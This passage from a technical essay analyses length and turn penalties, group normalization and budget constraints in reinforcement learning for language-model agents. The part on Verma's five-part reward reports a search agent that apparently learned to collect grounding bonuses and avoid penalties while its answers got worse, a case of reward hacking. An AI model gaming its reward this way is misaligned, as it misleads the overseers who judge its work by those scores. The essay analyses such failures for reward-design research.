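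*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses a looser rule: a response with the group's top reward and average length must keep a non-negative advantage, but longer ones may have a negative advantage. Even this can fail when every response gets the top reward. Another option is to discard groups whose responses all score the same. In *APR*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant that does this, and chose it for how it handles length penalties. The filter has to compare task success rather than total reward, since a length penalty makes the totals differ even when every answer is correct.

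### Normalizing success and cost separately

The simplest repair is to skip the division, as in the variant Lambert describes. In the all-failure example at w = 0.01, the advantages then range from +0.003 to −0.003, so the coefficient has the effect its value implies. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this on a tool-calling task with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. Over five runs, the model learned to make correct calls about as well as with ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76% under GRPO. Skipping the division can evidently make one of the rewards too weak to learn from.

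Their own method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately. It normalizes success and cost within the group, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds them. Finally, it rescales the advantages across the whole batch of tasks.

Liu, Dong and colleagues normalize each reward separately to avoid a loss of information in GRPO. Suppose there are two attempts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and the first attempt earns neither reward. GRPO gives the attempts the same advantages whether the second earns one reward or both. With separate normalization, the advantages are twice as large when the second attempt earns both.

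It also stops the coefficient from cancelling. The table shows the difference in advantage, before the final rescaling, between two rollouts with the same outcome but costs of 0.4 and 0.8.

| Group of four | GRPO, w = 0.01 | GRPO, w = 0.1 | GDPO, w = 0.01 | GDPO, w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed or all fail | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Two succeed | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 0.18 |

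Under GDPO, the pressure to reduce cost no longer depends on how often the policy succeeds. However, w now applies to one standard deviation of cost within the group, whereas before it was the amount of task success that one unit of cost cancelled out. So a task on which every attempt takes five or six turns gets as much pressure as one on which attempts take from two to twenty.

In tests on math problems, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. The length reward was 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 55.4% to 50.2% under GRPO and to 53.1% under GDPO. The share of its answers over the limit fell from 85.6% to 2.1% under GRPO and to 0.2% under GDPO.

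The weight remained a poor control over answer length. Liu, Dong and colleagues held the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. Their explanation is that the model learns to stay short first at almost any weight, because this is much easier than learning to solve hard problems. In a similar run with equal weights, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. The weight had a steadier effect once they gave the length reward only to correct answers, an approach the next section covers.

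*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses GDPO to train an agent that answers questions by searching. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026), a practitioner, describes four attempts at a similar approach in a multi-turn search agent. He normalized five reward components separately: answer quality, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. None of the four versions did better than his existing system, which normalized a single combined reward.

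Normalizing the reward components separately changes their relative size. A cost term that was tiny next to answer quality becomes just as large, unless the designer also reduces its weight. That would fit Verma's observation that the signal from answer quality became diluted. Verma blames correlation between the components. An agent that searches well tends to give better answers and also to spend more, so he thinks the separate signals partly cancel. But quality and cost also oppose each other in a combined reward.

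The report is weak evidence against GDPO itself. Verma says his method is distinct from NVIDIA's GDPO, despite the shared initials. One of the four runs ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable, and he gives no final scores to show how far behind they were. Still, the number of turns per task jumped in these runs, and the reward fell about 15 steps later. Average turns may therefore be worth tracking as a warning sign as well as a measure of efficiency.

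### Where accuracy peaks

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models with several kinds and strengths of length penalty and compared the results by average answer length. One penalty reduces the reward for a correct answer by up to a fraction α, depending on how long the answer is relative to other correct answers to the same problem. They tried values of α up to 1.0. Another subtracts β × length × the success rate on that problem. With β at 0.0001, the penalty is 0.01 per 100 tokens on a problem the model always solves and a sixteenth of that on one it solves once in 16 attempts.

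The second penalty is meant to be smaller on hard problems. But the success rate is the same for every rollout in a group, so in a uniform group the division cancels the success rate along with β.

In an early version of the study, the effect of the penalty depended on the model. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no prior training in long reasoning, became less accurate with every increase in the penalty. A model of similar size that had already learned to reason from a larger model was most accurate with a moderate penalty, which produced answers of intermediate length. In a later version with three models, accuracy peaked or levelled off as answers got longer in most tests. In one AIME 2024 result, accuracy was 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when training without a penalty produced answers of over 12,000 tokens. The exceptions were two models on AIME 2025, the hardest of the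 math tests, where accuracy kept rising with length, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other.

To find out why long answers can do worse, Nohara and colleagues sampled up to 64 answers per problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. In the models with the longest answers, it was correct at least as often as before, but individual answers varied more around it, while in the models with the shortest answers, the most common answer was wrong more often. Taking a vote over many samples could recover the accuracy that the long-answer models lose to this variation, but a user normally receives only one answer.

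The result held when they gave every configuration the same computing time and when they doubled the maximum answer length in testing. But each point on these curves is a separate training run, and runs can differ for other reasons. One run with β = 0.0001 failed, then completed when they restarted it with the same settings.

### Does a fixed penalty shorten answers too early?

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Tokens Matter* that any fixed length penalty lowers accuracy. They assume that accuracy rises with length L up to some length L* and then stays flat. With a penalty of w per token, a policy trained on Acc(L) − w·L settles at the length where one more token adds exactly w to accuracy. Tokens beyond L* add nothing, so for any w above zero the policy stops before L*, while accuracy is still rising.

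A penalty of w per turn may reduce success only slightly. Suppose success is 0.90 at eight turns or more, and 0.90 − 0.01·(8 − L)² at any smaller number of turns L. With w = 0.01, the policy settles at 7.5 turns and success falls by a quarter of a percentage point. With w = 0.05, it settles at 5.5 turns and success falls by about six points. On a curve that levels off smoothly like this, the loss grows with the square of the weight, so a small weight removes the least useful turns with little loss of success. The policy is also doing what the designer specified, since each turn it gives up would have added less than w to success.

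The assumption that accuracy never falls with length is harder to defend, because Nohara and colleagues found cases where it does. In those cases, some of their runs without a penalty went well past the length where accuracy peaked, so a moderate penalty could improve accuracy by correcting the overshoot. The curve is also only a correlation between accuracy and the length L that answers happen to have. Hard problems tend to have long answers, so forcing the same model to write less on the same problem could have a different effect.

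Liu, Cao and colleagues propose rewarding length while accuracy is improving and penalizing it afterwards. Their mathematics doesn't show that this is better than a fixed penalty. The schedule ends with a positive penalty, and the policy then settles at the length where one more token adds as much to accuracy as the penalty subtracts, as it would under a fixed penalty of the same size. A better argument for delaying the penalty is that the relationship between length and accuracy changes during training. A model that is still learning to reason may need long attempts to discover what works, which would explain why penalties hurt Qwen3-1.7B-Base at every strength.

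Their experiments only partly support the argument. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO, an older method that uses a second model to predict the expected reward instead of averaging over a group. The cancellation described above therefore doesn't arise. They compared training without a length reward with five earlier length rewards, including one that adapts to difficulty. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was 81.4% without a length reward. Four of the five length rewards stayed within about one point of that while cutting 14% to 49% of the tokens. The fifth cut 64% and lost seven points. On AIME 2024, none of the five did worse than the run without a length reward, but the test has 30 problems and the model answered each once, so a difference of two problems is nearly seven points.

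They also tested their schedule without the part of their method that penalizes only unimportant tokens. The schedule alone scored lower than training with no length reward on MATH500 (79.0%) and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems (84.3% against 85.4%), but higher on the two harder sets. The full method reached 82.2% on MATH500 with a third of the tokens, so most of its advantage there seems to come from choosing which tokens to penalize.

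### From single answers to conversations

Nearly all of these sweeps concern single responses to math and coding problems. Few cover conversations or tool use, where the nearest equivalent is Zeng and colleagues' comparison of a coefficient of 0.01 with zero. The experiments with Verma's search agent and GDPO's tool-calling test varied the normalization but not the penalty per turn.

The same arithmetic applies to any assistant trained with group normalization, but turns are whole numbers, and often small ones. Suppose a request is clear and all eight attempts succeed. Seven answer immediately, and one takes an extra turn to ask a question first. If only turns are penalized, the attempt with the question gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whatever the value of w. The designer may want this for a clear request, but it is a remarkably strong correction for one extra message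 when the nominal penalty is, say, 0.001.

The same numbers apply if the request is vague and all eight attempts fail. Seven guess wrongly, and one asks a sensible question but makes poor use of the reply. Training then discourages the only attempt that was on the way to solving the task, and a smaller w would not prevent this.

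## Penalties that count only when the task succeeds

A success gate sets the cost term to zero for every failed attempt. In the last example above, seven attempts guess wrongly and one asks a sensible question before failing. With a gate, all eight earn 0 and get an advantage of 0, so training no longer discourages the question, though it doesn't encourage it either. The gate changes nothing in groups where every attempt succeeds.

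### From a switch to a discount

The gate G is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When success is all or nothing, task success S is the same number, so

S − w·K·G = G·(1 − w·K).

On the left, the gate switches the penalty term on or off. On the right, the penalty is written as a discount on the reward for success. At w = 0.05, a success keeps half of its reward after ten turns. After 25 turns the discount is 125% and the reward is −0.25, which is less than any failure earns. The gate therefore guarantees that successes score higher than failures only if the discount also has an upper limit.

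Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, build in such a limit. Take an answer of length L to a problem whose correct answers have mean length m and standard deviation s. Its reward is

R = G·(1 − α·σ((L − m)/s)),

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty coefficient α can be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

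Suppose three of four attempts succeed, in 2, 4 and 6 turns, and the fourth fails after one turn.

| Attempt | Sigmoid | Reward at α = 0.1 | Reward at α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, 2 turns | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Success, 4 turns | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Success, 6 turns | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Failure, 1 turn | not used | 0 | 0 |

However long a success takes, the sigmoid stays below 1, so the reward stays above 1 − α. At α = 0.4 every success earns more than 0.6 and every failure earns 0. No failure can outscore a success as long as α is below 1. (Nohara and colleagues, who used the same reward in the experiments above, went as far as α = 1, where a very slow success is worth almost nothing but still more than a failure.)

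The formula compares each answer with the policy's other correct answers to the same problem. A correct answer of average length always keeps 1 − α/2 of its reward, whether the average is 4 turns or 40. As correct answers get shorter, the average falls too, so the pressure to be brief continues.

### A correct ranking does not guarantee accuracy

The guarantee applies to single rollouts. A policy can still raise its average reward by giving up some successes, because its level of effort is set before the outcome is known.

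The invented policies A and C show this. If failures take as long as successes, a gated penalty of w per turn gives policy A an average reward of 0.60·(1 − 2w) and policy C an average of 0.90·(1 − 8w). Policy C is ahead when w is below 0.05. Above that, A is ahead, although it solves 30 fewer tasks per hundred. The weighted sum switches from C to A at the same value, so here the gate makes no difference to the choice. (The exact match is an accident of the numbers: both policies spend an average of 0.8 turns per conversation on failures.)

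Arora and Zanette prove that their reward preserves accuracy, but only in an idealized setting. They assume that the model can learn any probabilities over a fixed set of answers, and that the set contains a correct answer to every problem. Under these assumptions, moving probability from a wrong answer to a correct one always raises the reward, so the best policy always answers correctly. A real model is often unsure which answer is right, and an assistant given a vague request is in a worse position because only the user has the information it needs.

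Their experiments measured how much accuracy the models kept on single responses to math problems. They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 100 steps at α = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. On MATH500, the larger model's answers shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 at α = 0.1, and accuracy fell by 1%. On AIME 2024, its answers shrank from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 at α = 0.2, and accuracy fell by 2%.

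Answers to both sets also got shorter at α = 0, so the penalty caused only part of that shortening. Compared with that run, the run at α = 0.2 used 22% fewer tokens on AIME and 77% fewer on the much easier GSM8K, where answers probably had more unnecessary text to cut.

At α = 0.4, accuracy fell further than at the other settings, even though every success still earned at least 0.6. Arora and Zanette think the answers shortened too fast for the model to adapt. *Think Right* (2025) similarly reports that length and accuracy both dropped sharply in an early experiment that simply favored shorter rollouts. The remedy was to give long correct answers a minimum length reward. One of Lee and colleagues' two runs without a penalty on wrong answers also collapsed, as described above.

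Group normalization makes this worse, because α cancels in groups where every attempt succeeds, just as w did above. Arora and Zanette therefore did not divide by the standard deviation. When they tested adding the division back, length fell rapidly and accuracy also fell.

### Comparing a search agent with its cheapest success

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, applied a gate to agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Their reward multiplies three numbers:

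R = G × (tool score) × (token score).

G is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The tool score compares each successful rollout with the successful rollout in its group that made the fewest tool calls. If δ is the number of extra calls divided by that minimum, the score is 2/(1 + e^δ). The token score works the same way.

| Cost relative to the cheapest success | Score | Reward if both tools and tokens are at this level |
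|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 times | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 2 times | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 3 times | 0.24 | 0.06 |

This discount is much steeper than Arora and Zanette's. A success at three times the minimum gets hardly more reward than a failure, and in many groups its reward would be below the mean, so training would discourage it.

If one attempt succeeds without any tools, the minimum is zero, so the formula divides by a tiny constant and every success that used a tool scores almost nothing. This may be what the designer wants when the agent knows the answer, and Xie and colleagues say that agents can answer many questions in GAIA, one of their tests, from memory. It would be harmful in an assistant penalized for the number of questions it asks, because a single lucky guess would make every success that began with a question score about the same as a failure.

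Xie and colleagues first trained their agents on examples of efficient, successful searches and then used reinforcement learning with this reward. Applied to Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open-source research agent, the two stages together cut tool calls by 17% to 58% on four tests. On GAIA, calls fell from 20.6 to 10.6 per question and accuracy went from 68.2% to 70.9%. The difference in accuracy is about three questions out of 103, so it is safer to say that accuracy did not fall than that it improved.

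They tested the parts of the reward on a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each cell below gives accuracy and the average number of tool calls.

| Training | XBench | BrowseComp | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 74.0%, 13.4 | 30.9%, 65.5 | 66.5%, 24.5 | 25.9%, 27.9 |
| Examples, then full reward | 77.0%, 10.9 | 32.8%, 47.2 | 69.9%, 20.1 | 27.8%, 19.5 |
| Without comparison to the cheapest success | 78.0%, 15.5 | 33.9%, 74.1 | 64.1%, 25.4 | 28.3%, 31.1 |
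| Without the gate | 44.0%, 1.4 | 0.7%, 0.2 | 13.6%, 0.1 | 12.4%, 1.2 |

The second and third rows are the most useful to compare. Without the term that compares each attempt to the most efficient successful one, the reward apparently depends only on correct answers. With the full reward, the agent made 21% to 37% fewer tool calls, while accuracy was about a point lower on three tests and six points higher on GAIA. So a gated penalty can save a lot of searching with little or no loss of accuracy, at least when the agent has already learned to search well.

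The last row provides little evidence about whether a gate works better than a weighted sum. Only the correctness term in the three-term product depends on the answer being right. Without it, the reward as written favors only brevity, so it is predictable that the agent would stop searching. A weighted sum would still have rewarded correct answers, but Xie and colleagues did not test one. They describe the agent's answers as immediate and empty, but the agent seems to have stopped only its searching, since it still wrote an average of 4,239 tokens per GAIA question.

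### Verma's five-part reward

Verma, whose experiments with separate normalization came up earlier, did compare a sum with a gate. His agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia. The original reward was a weighted sum of the same five parts: answer quality, a bonus for grounding the answer in the retrieved text, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. The measure of answer quality was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer.

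Only F1 depends on the answer being right. The agent could earn the grounding bonus and avoid all three penalties with a wrong answer, and it seems to have learned to do so. At step 500, it matched the reference answer exactly on 26.8% of test questions. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and about 88% of answers were grounded, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, responses hit the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

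He writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but his log records about one search per question at step 1,000. One search fits the reward better than many, since it is the minimum the agent needs to have something to cite.

Verma's new reward multiplies the other four parts, taken together as A, by a gate that opens gradually:

R = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·A.

The gate F1·σ(F1) is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.05 at F1 = 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. A completely wrong answer now gets no reward for being well grounded, and a nearly right one gets some.

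His argument for a gradual gate is partly mistaken. He says it keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO and similar methods never differentiate the reward and use only its value for each rollout. A gradual gate helps because attempts with partly correct answers get different rewards, which training can compare. However, when an answer is partly right, the agent can still trade correctness for the other parts of the reward. If A is 1, an answer with F1 = 0.5 earns 0.81, slightly more than an answer with F1 = 0.8 and A = 0.

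Verma also tried removing pieces of the new design:

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 only | Searched excessively and collapsed; stopped near step 600 |
| Weighted sum, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate with a constant weight | Worst of the versions that changed the reward's structure |
| Gate, without a separate method for keeping the agent's choices varied | Survived, but progress was erratic |
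| No grounding bonus | Ran out of memory near step 618 |
| No penalty for tool calls | Paused near step 250 |
| No penalty for repeated searches | Not yet run |

These results support the claim that the agent did better with the gate than without it. They don't show that the gate prevents collapse, because the version without it didn't collapse either. They also don't show which of the four other parts matter, because none of the tests of those parts finished.

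This is one practitioner's account of one agent. Verma lists a single outcome for each version and doesn't give the number of random seeds, so it is safest to assume he ran each version once. He calculates that establishing a difference of five percentage points takes about 16 runs per version. He also reports that two evaluations of his best agent gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and that he has not resolved the conflict. That gap is wider than the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% that he attributes to the agent exploiting its reward. His explanation is plausible and illustrates well how a sum of independent bonuses can go wrong, but the experiment needs repeating.

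### Gating a bonus for more effort

A gate can also prevent abuse of a bonus for using more resources. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained a search agent for conditions where slightly rewording a query can bring up completely different results. Such an agent often needs to keep trying, but an ungated bonus for each search would encourage pointless searches.

The bonus for tool calls is proportional to the reward for the answer. A judge model grades the answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the answer reward is 0.9 times the grade. Each tool call adds 0.5% of the answer reward, up to 15% at 30 calls. An answer graded 0 gets no bonus, however many calls the assistant makes. A fully correct answer earns 0.90 with no calls and 1.035 with 30 or more.

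An answer graded 0.75 earns at most 0.78 with the full bonus, less than the 0.90 a fully correct answer earns without it. The same holds at every other grade, so extra searching can never make up for a worse answer. Verma's gate doesn't have this property, and neither does the engagement score in CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues add whether or not the task succeeds.

The trained agent beat the model it started from on all three tests, by 2.1 to 8.7 percentage points. Nong and colleagues never trained without the bonus, so we can't tell how much it contributed. They found large effects from two other changes, raising the limit on the text in a rollout and adding a rule for dropping old search results. In testing, the agent made an average of 54.9 tool calls, well past the point where the bonus stops growing. If training rollouts were similar, most correct answers got the maximum bonus, so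 it did little to favor one over another.

### When the gate rarely opens

A gated penalty has almost no effect on very hard tasks. If the policy solves a task 2% of the time, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and only 1% contain at least two, the minimum for comparing the efficiency of successful attempts. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) strengthens this effect by reducing the length penalty when few attempts in a group are correct. With its coefficient at 0.2, the penalty on a given relative length is about 2.4 times as large when eight attempts succeed as when two do.

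This seems a mild problem for a penalty on length. There is little point in making the assistant quicker until it has learned to solve the task, and a reward for success alone would give it no more to learn from.

The problem is more serious for bonuses that help the agent learn. A gate on the grounding bonus, for example, withholds it from agents early in training, which need it most. Verma warns of this and recommends training on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier tasks. Xie and colleagues trained on examples first, using questions that their agent solved in one to three of four tries. Verma also advises leaving penalties for malformed actions, unsafe actions and loops outside the gate, since these matter even when the task fails. Contrary to this advice, his own search agent's penalty for malformed calls was inside the gate, while Nong and colleagues keep theirs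 outside.

### Scores between failure and success

When success is graded on a scale, a simple threshold can give better work a lower reward. Suppose a penalty of 0.05 per turn applies only when the score reaches 0.7. After eight turns, work that scores 0.69 receives a reward of 0.69, but work that scores 0.71 receives only 0.31. The assistant does better by stopping just short of the threshold. The right threshold also depends on the task. Scores in Zeng and colleagues' writing task were around 0.19, so with a threshold of 0.5 the penalty would hardly ever apply.

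Multiplying the whole score by the discount avoids the jump. With a discount of 40%, the two pieces of work earn 0.41 and 0.43. A quick mediocre answer can still beat a slow good one. For example, a score of 0.6 with a 5% discount becomes 0.57, while a score of 0.8 with a 35% discount becomes 0.52. The designer can prevent this by using a few separate grades and keeping the maximum discount small. With the five grades that Nong and colleagues use, a discount of less than 25% ensures that a slow full success outscores a quick answer one grade lower.

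### Long conversations that fail

A gated reward gives the same score to a failure after two turns and a failure after twenty, although the second wastes far more of the user's time. This is the most serious objection to the method for assistants that talk to people.

Applying the penalty only to successes affects when an assistant should give up. Suppose that after ten turns there is a 5% chance that another ten would solve the task. Under a weighted sum with w = 0.05, those ten turns add a penalty of 0.5 and only 0.05 in expected success, so the assistant should stop and say it can't help. Under Arora and Zanette's reward with α = 0.4, a success earns at least 0.6, so continuing has an expected reward of at least 0.03. Stopping earns nothing, so the assistant should continue as long as it has any chance of success.

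One reply is that an agent that learns to be economical in successful attempts will also be economical in failed ones, because it can't tell midway whether an attempt will succeed. There is some evidence for this. On BrowseComp, Xie and colleagues found that many of the original agent's failures ran past 100 tool calls, and that training with the gated reward greatly reduced this long tail. But the agent had also learned from examples of short searches, so the reward may not explain the whole reduction.

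Designers can also penalize only the worst failures. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* gives a reward of 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that exceeds the length limit. The equivalent for an assistant would be a penalty for reaching the maximum number of turns. A wrong answer just before the limit would then score higher than no answer, which may be acceptable for a trivia question but not for a change to someone's flight.

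A small, capped penalty on all failures would also keep successes ranked above failures. But with group normalization, it would again reinforce quick failures, which the gate had stopped. A budget limits average resource use across all conversations, including failed ones, so it avoids the choice between penalizing failures and ignoring them.

According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), AutoThink, a method for training reasoning models, lowers the reward for longer correct answers but raises it for longer wrong ones, to encourage thorough work on problems the model can't yet solve. That may make sense when the extra text is private reasoning. If the extra text were turns of conversation, the reward would favor long failed conversations, the failures that users like least.

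### The coefficient remains

With a gate, the designer still has to decide how much reward a success should lose for being slow. In Arora and Zanette's training runs, a larger penalty weight α consistently gave shorter answers and lower accuracy. α therefore controls the tradeoff, but they point out that it doesn't correspond to any particular length. A designer who needs answers under 3,000 tokens has to train with several values of α and see which comes closest.

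Xie and colleagues' reward has no adjustable coefficient, but its formula still fixes a trade-off between efficiency and success, one that few designers would choose deliberately. A success that uses twice the minimum number of tool calls and tokens earns 0.29. If a group contains a success that uses the minimum, a strategy that succeeds 30% of the time with the minimum therefore earns slightly more on average than one that always succeeds but uses twice as many.

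## Trade-offs that no fixed weight can reach

With a weighted or gated reward, a designer can train at one coefficient after another until the balance looks right. Some balances, however, don't correspond to any coefficient. In the invented three-policy example, A solves 60% of tasks in 2 turns on average, B 72% in 5 and C 90% in 8. Their average rewards under the weighted sum are:

| w | A | B | C |
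|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The best policy still switches from C to A at w = 0.05, and B is not the best at any weight. B beats A only if the penalty for its three extra turns is less than the 0.12 it adds to success, so w must be below 0.04. B beats C only if the penalty it avoids by taking three fewer turns is more than the 0.18 of success it gives up, so w must be above 0.06.

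With the gated penalty worked out in the previous section, B does no better than tie with A and C, at w = 0.05.

### Meeting a budget with a coin

Under a budget of five turns, B is the best single policy, with a success rate of 0.72. But the service could choose between A and C with a fair coin toss at the start of each conversation. Of 100 conversations, the 50 with A solve 30 tasks in 100 turns, and the 50 with C solve 45 in 400. Together they solve 75 tasks in 500 turns, three more than B solves in the same number of turns.

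A language model already samples its messages at random, so it doesn't need an actual coin. It could open with a question half the time and answer immediately the other half.

Users would notice the difference, though. Each gets either two turns with a 60% chance of success or eight turns with a 90% chance, so two people with the same request may get very different service. If users leave after five turns, and C has solved nothing by then, the coin solves only 30 tasks per hundred, while B still solves 72 if all its conversations take exactly five turns. But if the budget exists because the operator has computing power for 500 turns per hundred conversations, the coin is better.

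### Which policies a weighted sum can find

The result for B holds for any policy that lies below the line between two others. A policy that chooses between A and C by coin toss earns the average of their rewards, which can't be more than the larger of the two. B takes as many turns on average as the coin-toss policy but succeeds less often, so it earns less than that policy, and therefore less than the better of A and C, whatever the value of w.

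Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explained this geometrically for optimization in general. A weighted sum can find every part of the Pareto frontier only if the frontier has no dents of this kind. Even without dents, evenly spaced weights can give unevenly spaced results. If success after L turns were 0.9 − 0.6/L, weights of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 would give about 7.7, 5.5, 4.5 and 3.9 turns. A designer who tries a few round numbers may get several similar assistants and miss a wide range between two of them.

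*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a mine owner who can send equipment to one of three sites. Two sites each have a single mineral. The third has both, but in smaller amounts, and on a plot of the two minerals it falls below the line between the other two. The owner may still prefer the third site because it partly satisfies the clients for each mineral. That preference is reasonable, but fixed prices for the minerals can't produce it. Similarly, a designer who prefers B to both A and C can't be valuing every turn at the same amount of success.

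Policies below the line, such as B, are worth finding only if the designer rules out random choice. If random choice is acceptable, the coin dominates B, so B is no longer on the Pareto frontier. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of the policies a weighted sum can find are then enough to reach the whole frontier. They give choosing a patient's treatment as an example of where randomness may be inappropriate.

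The gaps also shrink when an assistant handles many kinds of request. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds, each with a two-turn policy and an eight-turn policy. The longer policy adds 0.01 to success per extra turn on the first kind, 0.02 on the second, and so on up to 0.10. At w = 0.055, the best assistant uses the longer policy for five kinds and the shorter one for the rest, which averages five turns. Changing the weight moves this average between 2 and 8 in steps of 0.6 turns. With a thousand kinds, the steps would be only 0.006 turns. Each user would still get either a short or a long conversation, but the length would depend on the request rather than on chance. This works only if the assistant can tell the kinds apart, and most of the coding agents that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested were poor at telling vague issues from clear ones.

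### Constrained Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. For an assistant, the state is the conversation so far, the action is its next message, and the user's reply determines the next state.

A *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds one or more costs with limits. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as a framework for meeting several cost constraints while pursuing a main objective. Write r for the reward at a step, cₖ for the k-th cost and dₖ for its limit:

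maximize E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ cₖ(s, a)] ≤ dₖ for every k,

where the sums run over the steps of a rollout. The five-turn budget is a single constraint with a cost of 1 per turn and a limit of 5. A designer could add a second limit on questions and a third on tokens.

Roijers and colleagues write that a policy that breaks a constraint is inferior to every policy that meets them all, however well it does on the objective. With a budget of five turns, policy A therefore ranks above a policy that solves 95% of tasks in 5.1 turns.

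### Why a matching multiplier exists

There is a close link between budgets and weights. Take the budgeted problem and subtract a penalty for exceeding the budget, with multiplier λ:

L(π, λ) = E[S] − λ·(E[K] − b).

Since λ·b is the same for every policy, the policy that maximizes L is also the best one under a weighted sum with w = λ. A policy within budget has E[K] − b at or below zero, so its L is at least as large as its success rate. The largest L at any λ is therefore an upper bound on the success that any policy can achieve within the budget. For a budget of five turns, the values are:

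| λ | A | B | C | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The lowest upper bound is 0.75, at λ = 0.05. The *duality gap* is the difference between this bound and the best success possible within the budget. Without the coin, the best is B's 0.72, so the gap is 0.03, which is how far B lies below the line from A to C. With the coin, the best is 0.75, so the gap is zero.

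*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that allowing random policies always closes the gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the constraints with room to spare. Here, A has three turns to spare.

Their proof uses how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, counting later steps for less. Average success and average cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. For any two policies and any mixing proportion, there is a third policy whose frequencies are exactly that mixture. An equal mixture of A and C picks its first message with the same probabilities as if the coin had chosen between them. If that message is a question that only C would ask, the mixture continues as C.

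The set of achievable combinations of success and resource use is therefore convex, meaning that if two points are achievable, so is every point on the line between them. The curve of best possible success against budget can't dip below a line between two of its points, so B's dent is gone. In the example, the curve rises from 0.60 at two turns through 0.75 at five to 0.90 at eight. At each budget within that range, a straight line touches the curve without passing below it anywhere, and the slope of that line, 0.05 in this example, is the matching multiplier.

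The theorem covers all possible policies, but training is limited to those a neural network can represent. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap then grows at most in proportion to the network's approximation error. They tested this on a small grid where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they computed the best route for each multiplier exactly, and shrank more slowly when the agent took one learning step at a time. With very coarse policies, the agent could not learn a successful route. Their convergence result assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for each multiplier, which no one can guarantee for a large language model.

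The result can also fail when the constraint has to hold across a range of possible environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is positive and closes only when the range shrinks to a single environment. Designers who train against simulated users may well want a budget to hold for many kinds of user, which the theorem doesn't cover.

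### Why knowing the multiplier is not enough

The matching multiplier in the example is 0.05, but a designer who trains with w = 0.05 still may not get an assistant that meets the budget. At that value, A, C and every mixture of them earn the same reward:

| Share of conversations with C | Success | Average turns | Reward at w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.675 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
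| 50% | 0.750 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.825 | 6.5 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 8.0 | 0.50 |

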